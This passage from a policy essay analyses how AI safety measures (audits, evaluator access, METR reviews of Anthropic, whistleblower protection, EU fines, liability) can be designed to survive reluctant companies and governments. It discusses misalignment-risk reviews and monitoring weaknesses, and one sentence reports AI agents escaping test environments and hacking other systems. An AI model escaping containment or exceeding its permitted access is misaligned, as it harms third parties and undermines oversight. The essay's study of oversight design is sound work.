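The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That is true of every frontier model, so if unpredictability were enough, the department could exclude any AI company it fell out with. The majority also relied on a loss of trust in Anthropic in particular, but that loss came from the same quarrel over limits. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C.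 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other kinds of threat.

In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

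People therefore still disagree about whether the government misused its power. Thayer would say that it used a security law for a security purpose. Even on that view, a company suffered for keeping two limits it had adopted to prevent harm, and other companies will have noticed. Davidson and colleagues want AI suppliers to refuse some uses even when powerful people ask for them, but the designation gives suppliers a reason to comply.

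Thayer's worry also deserves an answer. A company that can decide what an army's software does has a good deal of power, and nobody elected it. Anthropic used that power to rule out surveillance of citizens, but another company could use it to extract money or favour a political ally.

### Bills that would let a government block models

The legislation Amodei proposed in November would let the US government block dangerous training. An official with that power could use it to stop a catastrophe, or to punish a company for its politics or for refusing a contract. The D.C. Circuit's decision suggests that courts may not examine the official's reasons very closely if the law is broadly worded and the official says national security is at stake.

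For a power like this, the share delivered in the formula for expected effect can be negative. Suppose a power to block models is worth 10 points under a government that uses it for safety and −15 under one that uses it against critics. It is then worth having only if the chance of the first kind of government is above 60%. If quick court review cut the harm from 15 points to 5, but also cut the benefit from 10 to 8 by delaying some justified orders, the power would be worth having if that chance were above about 38%.

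Court review has a drawback. A court that demanded proof of danger would allow models in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show whether a model is safe. Still, the dispute with Anthropic gives legislators a good reason to withhold the power to block models from any department that also buys them, since its officials will sometimes want a concession from the company they are judging.

### The least welcome user

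A proposer can check for these problems by asking what the user they would least want to have a method or power would do with it. People will disagree about who that is. Someone who trusts the present government can consider what the next one might do, and someone who trusts Anthropic can consider what a thief might do with its model weights.

Almost anything useful looks bad by this standard, so evaluators have to compare what a proposal would let its user do with what that user could do already. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could also block questions about a massacre, but censors have had filters for decades and would gain little from a new one. A reliable way to make an AI system obey its owner would give a dictator something he can't get now, because the people who work for him sometimes refuse orders.

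The question can also reveal uses that a proposer would easily miss. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties as a defence against coups. A dictator would want the same checks, to make sure that his AI systems were loyal only to him. The checks protect the public only if someone outside his control can run them and publish the results.

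## Designing proposals for implementers who do not share their aims

Outside checks are also the usual remedy for an implementer that is merely reluctant. But an outside checker can come to depend on the organisation it checks. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the plant's pollution and report to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays its auditors. The rules looked strict. A dishonest auditor could lose its licence, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

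Yet Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants, auditors and the regulator all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

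The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

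Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true share was 59%, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues. The new arrangement made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

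The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserves its harshest penalties. If the regulator had ignored the audits, better auditing would probably have changed little.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new arrangement did not significantly change this. The researchers knew of no government that had changed auditors' incentives so thoroughly. When the US Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, it left out a requirement that companies change auditors regularly, which three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended. 3ie's *Using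 evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes the researchers' later efforts to promote their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### What would carry over to AI

Governments could easily copy a central pool by charging every frontier AI company a fee and paying evaluators from the proceeds. But a company can also influence an evaluator by controlling access to its data and staff. METR took no payment for its largest assessment of Anthropic, but it still needed that access, which Anthropic could refuse next time. Evaluators would therefore need a right of access as well as an independent income.

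Random assignment requires several qualified evaluators, and AI has few. Choosing at random between two organisations that both want to stay on good terms with the companies wouldn't achieve much.

Random re-checks work best on auditors who file many reports. If each report has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of facing at least one re-check. An AI evaluator might write only two large reviews a year. If both were too lenient, the chance that either would be re-checked is 36%. A second team would therefore have to repeat part of every review.

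The re-checks in Gujarat also had a right answer to find, since two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Evaluators could repeat a test of a model's hacking ability in much the same way, but they might disagree in good faith about whether a company monitors its models well enough. Paying for accuracy would suit factual questions, such as whether a test finished before the release, better than questions of judgement.

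### Reviews of whether a company follows its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for outside checks on safety frameworks. In a compliance review, an outside body checks whether a company is doing what its framework promises, not whether the promises are good enough. Anthropic and G42 had already pledged to commission such reviews.

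No existing type of firm has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms know how to review compliance and keep secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but had never carried out a compliance review when the plan appeared. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two, and set out three levels of ambition.

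| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | An accounting firm | An accounting firm and an evaluation firm | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and the company's technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
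| If the company hasn't complied | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

An unwilling company would choose the minimalist version. An accounting firm would read the company's organisation chart, the company would announce that a review had taken place, and nothing else would have to happen. The comprehensive version is much better, but the company would still choose its reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviewers want to keep large clients. They recommend a firm that sells the company no other services, and note that reviewers also have a reputation to protect. Both points are sensible, but Gujarat's auditors risked losing their licences and many still filed false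 reports.

A company can also make a review easier to pass by loosening the document the reviewer has to use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a charge by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to go with its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Calvin, the weaker document has no binding terms on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. That may be a good reason, but a company could follow such a document fully and still use a dangerous model internally.

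### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic suggest how much outsiders can find out when a company is fairly cooperative. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed. The review affected a document but, as far as outsiders can tell, not a model.

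*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

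For this review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, and did neither. But a veto makes even favourable reviews less informative, because readers can't know what a company would have blocked. If half of all reviews were unfavourable and companies blocked half of those, only a third of the published reviews would be unfavourable.

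Anthropic has since offered more, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

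METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, showed how much that power matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

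Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. But the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusion. METR was free to say where a redaction mattered and to describe in general terms what it covered, which is more than a simple non-disclosure agreement would have allowed.

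The review still told outsiders something they wouldn't have learned from the company. Anthropic's public report in August had put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", which mattered because the company's threshold was a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

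METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders lacked this kind of figure when OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. It may have had a good reason, but an unwilling company could cancel any check that was going badly.

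### How independent METR is

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR staff. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

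These ties don't seem to have made METR especially lenient, since it published several conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. The ties would matter more with a company that wanted to exploit them. METR acknowledged after a pilot review in 2025 that its practices wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the review. It also noted in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

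In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so investigators should focus on producing evidence that outside scientists can interpret themselves. Readers could then also judge the evaluators, and a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

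The November assessment fell well short of this ideal. One improvement would be to have someone outside the company decide on redactions. A government office, for instance, could read the full text and allow only redactions with a stated security or competitive reason. Anthropic could still argue that a passage would help its rivals, but it would have to persuade the outside reviewer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

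Evaluators also learn a lot from talking with staff, but employees can be reluctant to speak. Homewood and colleagues list reasons including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and the money that staff stand to make if the company does well. They recommend private interviews and clear rules about what employees may tell a reviewer.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that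 the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and said that talking to METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a fair rule about confidential information, and an employee can break it while doing useful safety work. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was or whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach on another subject the same way.

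The effect on other employees may not depend on who was right. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably now say less, and a company that wanted silence would prefer to keep the rule vague. A written agreement between company and evaluator, listing what staff may share and whom to ask when in doubt, would protect honest employees and make real breaches easier to prove.

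### What an unwilling company could do about stronger measures

Most of these weaknesses come from the company's freedom to refuse. A law can reduce that freedom, though each of the main legal instruments leaves an unwilling company some leeway.

The European Commission has had the strongest powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

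A company could argue that the law doesn't apply to it, and some lawyers already argue that a research exemption covers this kind of testing. It could also keep its most capable model for internal use, where a restriction on sales would have little effect. Or it could treat the fine as a business expense. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay at most €600 million. If it saw a one in ten chance of having to pay, the expected fine would be at most €60 million, and breaking the rule would be worthwhile for any larger gain. The US sulphur dioxide fine, by contrast, was far higher than the cost of complying.

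Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than officials who wait for documents. The draft SAFE AI Act, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would place government evaluators in AI companies. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The Act's evaluators wouldn't need the company's invitation, which removes Gyges's objection about authority. An unwilling company could still hold important discussions without them, answer their questions slowly or offer the best of them jobs. German banks underestimated their risks even though supervisors had approved their models. Timing is also a problem, because most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and the pace continues, the company would in that time make as much progress as it used to make in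 about three years.

The same draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Under this rule, officials don't need to know which safeguards work, because the company has a reason to find out. But no company can pay more than it owns. If a company worth $200 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so it would have too little reason to prevent disasters of that size. It could also move risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, or settle claims on condition that the victims kept quiet.

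Whistleblower protections help bring to light problems that no evaluator would think to ask about. But an unwilling company could tell fewer people about its riskiest projects, or dismiss someone who spoke up and give another reason. A law could require the company to prove its reason if it dismisses an employee soon after they report a problem. Even then, the employee might spend years in court and struggle to find work in a small industry.

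These measures work better together because an employee can tell an embedded evaluator where to look, and the evaluator's findings can support a fine or a lawsuit. But their effect still depends on the body that has to act on the findings, as the Nimrod's advisers and crews found in different ways.

### Strict standards and the chance of adoption

Stronger measures are harder to get adopted. Suppose an AI company can choose between two audit standards. Under the strict one, an outside organisation audits the company every quarter, and the company may not start a training run above a certain size without strong evidence that the run is safe. Under the flexible one, the company designs its own audits and reports to an outside organisation anything its team considers dangerous. Most companies would prefer the flexible standard, which would probably reduce the danger less.

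Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strict standard would be worth 40 points if companies carried it out in full and has a 20% chance of adoption, while the flexible one would be worth 10 points and has a 90% chance. The flexible standard then looks slightly better, at 9 expected points to 8. But an unwilling company can adopt the flexible standard and find nothing dangerous, because its own team defines "dangerous". If companies delivered 30% of the flexible standard's benefit and 60% of the strict one's, the strict standard would be better, at 4.8 points to 2.7. A comparison that accounts for the chance of adoption but not for how companies would carry out each standard will tend to favour standards that are easy to evade.

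A weak standard can also make companies less likely to adopt a better one. If several organisations publish competing standards, companies will tend to adopt the least demanding. They can then tell critics that they already follow a standard, which reduces the pressure to adopt a stricter one.

Strictness and adoption don't always conflict. Companies want good cybersecurity for their own reasons, at least against ordinary thieves. Clear evidence of danger can make company leaders accept a stricter rule, and an incident can do so quickly, as the Hugging Face break-in seems to have done at OpenAI.

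When a proposer has to give something up, it's usually better to make the rule cheaper for the company than to let the company judge its own compliance. A yearly outside audit of a few important safeguards would be cheaper than a quarterly audit of everything, and more useful than a long internal audit whose result the company could choose. Congress made this kind of concession when it gave power companies their sulphur allowances for free but kept the cap on emissions.

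### Whether strict rules destroy goodwill

Designing for the least willing company follows Hume's maxim that a constitution should treat everyone as a knave. The main objection is that this can make willing people less willing. The best-known evidence comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini spent four weeks counting parents who collected their children late, then had six of the centres fine parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for being at least ten minutes late.

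Late arrivals roughly doubled at these centres. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving late about as often as they had under it. Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. The fine seems to have turned lateness into a service they could buy, and the guilt didn't return when the fine ended.

Samuel Bowles, another economist, builds on such results in *The Moral Economy* (2016). He argues that an incentive can weaken people's moral reasons for acting, though policymakers often assume it just adds to them. People may take the incentive as a sign that the authorities distrust them, or that the matter is a commercial one in which they can think only of themselves. He gives the example of Boston's fire department, which limited paid sick leave in 2001 and began docking the pay of firefighters who took more. About ten times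 as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before.

AI companies also depend on goodwill. Staff at Anthropic built its filters against biological weapons partly because they took a public promise seriously. If a law listed exactly which tests to run and fined companies for each omission, employees might stop looking for dangers the law didn't mention. Managers might decide that a late safety test was worth the fine, as the parents did.

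One reply is that the fine in Haifa was very small, and another is that the centres gave no moral reason for it. Bowles himself doesn't reject incentives. He contrasts Haifa with Ireland, which introduced a small tax on plastic bags in 2002 after the government had explained why the bags were a problem. Bag use fell by more than 90% within weeks, and the tax seems to have strengthened people's sense that using the bags was wrong.

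Gujarat is a better comparison for companies under competitive pressure. Honest auditors there had to compete with firms that sold clean reports for less than the cost of an honest audit. Stricter checks made the auditors more truthful, and the old system doesn't seem to have been preserving any goodwill. Careful AI companies are in a similar position if less careful ones can skip expensive safeguards. A rule that binds every company lets the careful ones act on their concerns while losing less ground to competitors.

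The objection does affect how a proposer should write the penalties. Harsh penalties for a worrying test result would give companies a reason not to find one, which was the trouble with the German banks. It would be better to penalise concealment heavily and treat a company that reports its own problem more leniently. The company would still have to fix the problem, so it shouldn't be able to treat the lighter penalty as a fee for leaving the problem alone. The explanation given with a rule also matters, because engineers are more likely to look beyond a list of required tests if regulators describe it as a minimum and say what it is for.

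### Questions to put to a proposal

A proposer can look for these problems in advance by asking:

- Who decides whether the company has complied, and who chose them?
- What is the least a company could do and still comply?
- What would an outsider need to see, and could the company withhold it?
- Would breaking the rule cost the company more than keeping it?
- What happens to an employee or a company that reports a problem honestly?
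- If the company kept only the cheapest part, would that part do any good?

Amodei proposes that companies wait at least 60 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each company decided what counts as "much stronger", few models would qualify, so someone else has to decide. A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applied to gains of at least 10 points on some scale, a company could build two models, each 6 points better than the last, without ever having to wait. To prevent this, the law would have to require that gains be measured from the last model that went through a waiting period.

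Outside evaluators would need to know when staff first used the model. METR learned when Anthropic's unreleased models became available to most employees, so an evaluator with good access can find the approximate date. But a small research group could start using the model weeks before everyone else. Only complete records of who used the model would reveal this earlier use, and evaluators would need a legal right to see them.

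The penalty would have to be very large. A company that secretly skipped the wait while its rivals complied could gain a good part of the roughly four months that Gould and Bostock estimated, which is a lot in such a close race. It might well consider a fine of 3% of turnover worth paying. Forbidding the company to use the model for a much longer period would take away that gain.

Researchers inside the company would probably notice early use before any evaluator did, so they would need a protected way to report it. A company that reported a breach by one of its teams should face a shorter ban than one that hid it.

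The easiest way to comply would be to leave the model idle for 60 days, which would still slow the race somewhat but would waste the chance to learn about the model. The law could require outside evaluators to test the model during the wait and let a regulator extend it if they found a serious problem, but each addition would make the bill harder to pass. The usage records and the protected reporting channel would be useful even without a compulsory wait, so a proposer who expected Congress to reject the full bill could ask for them first.
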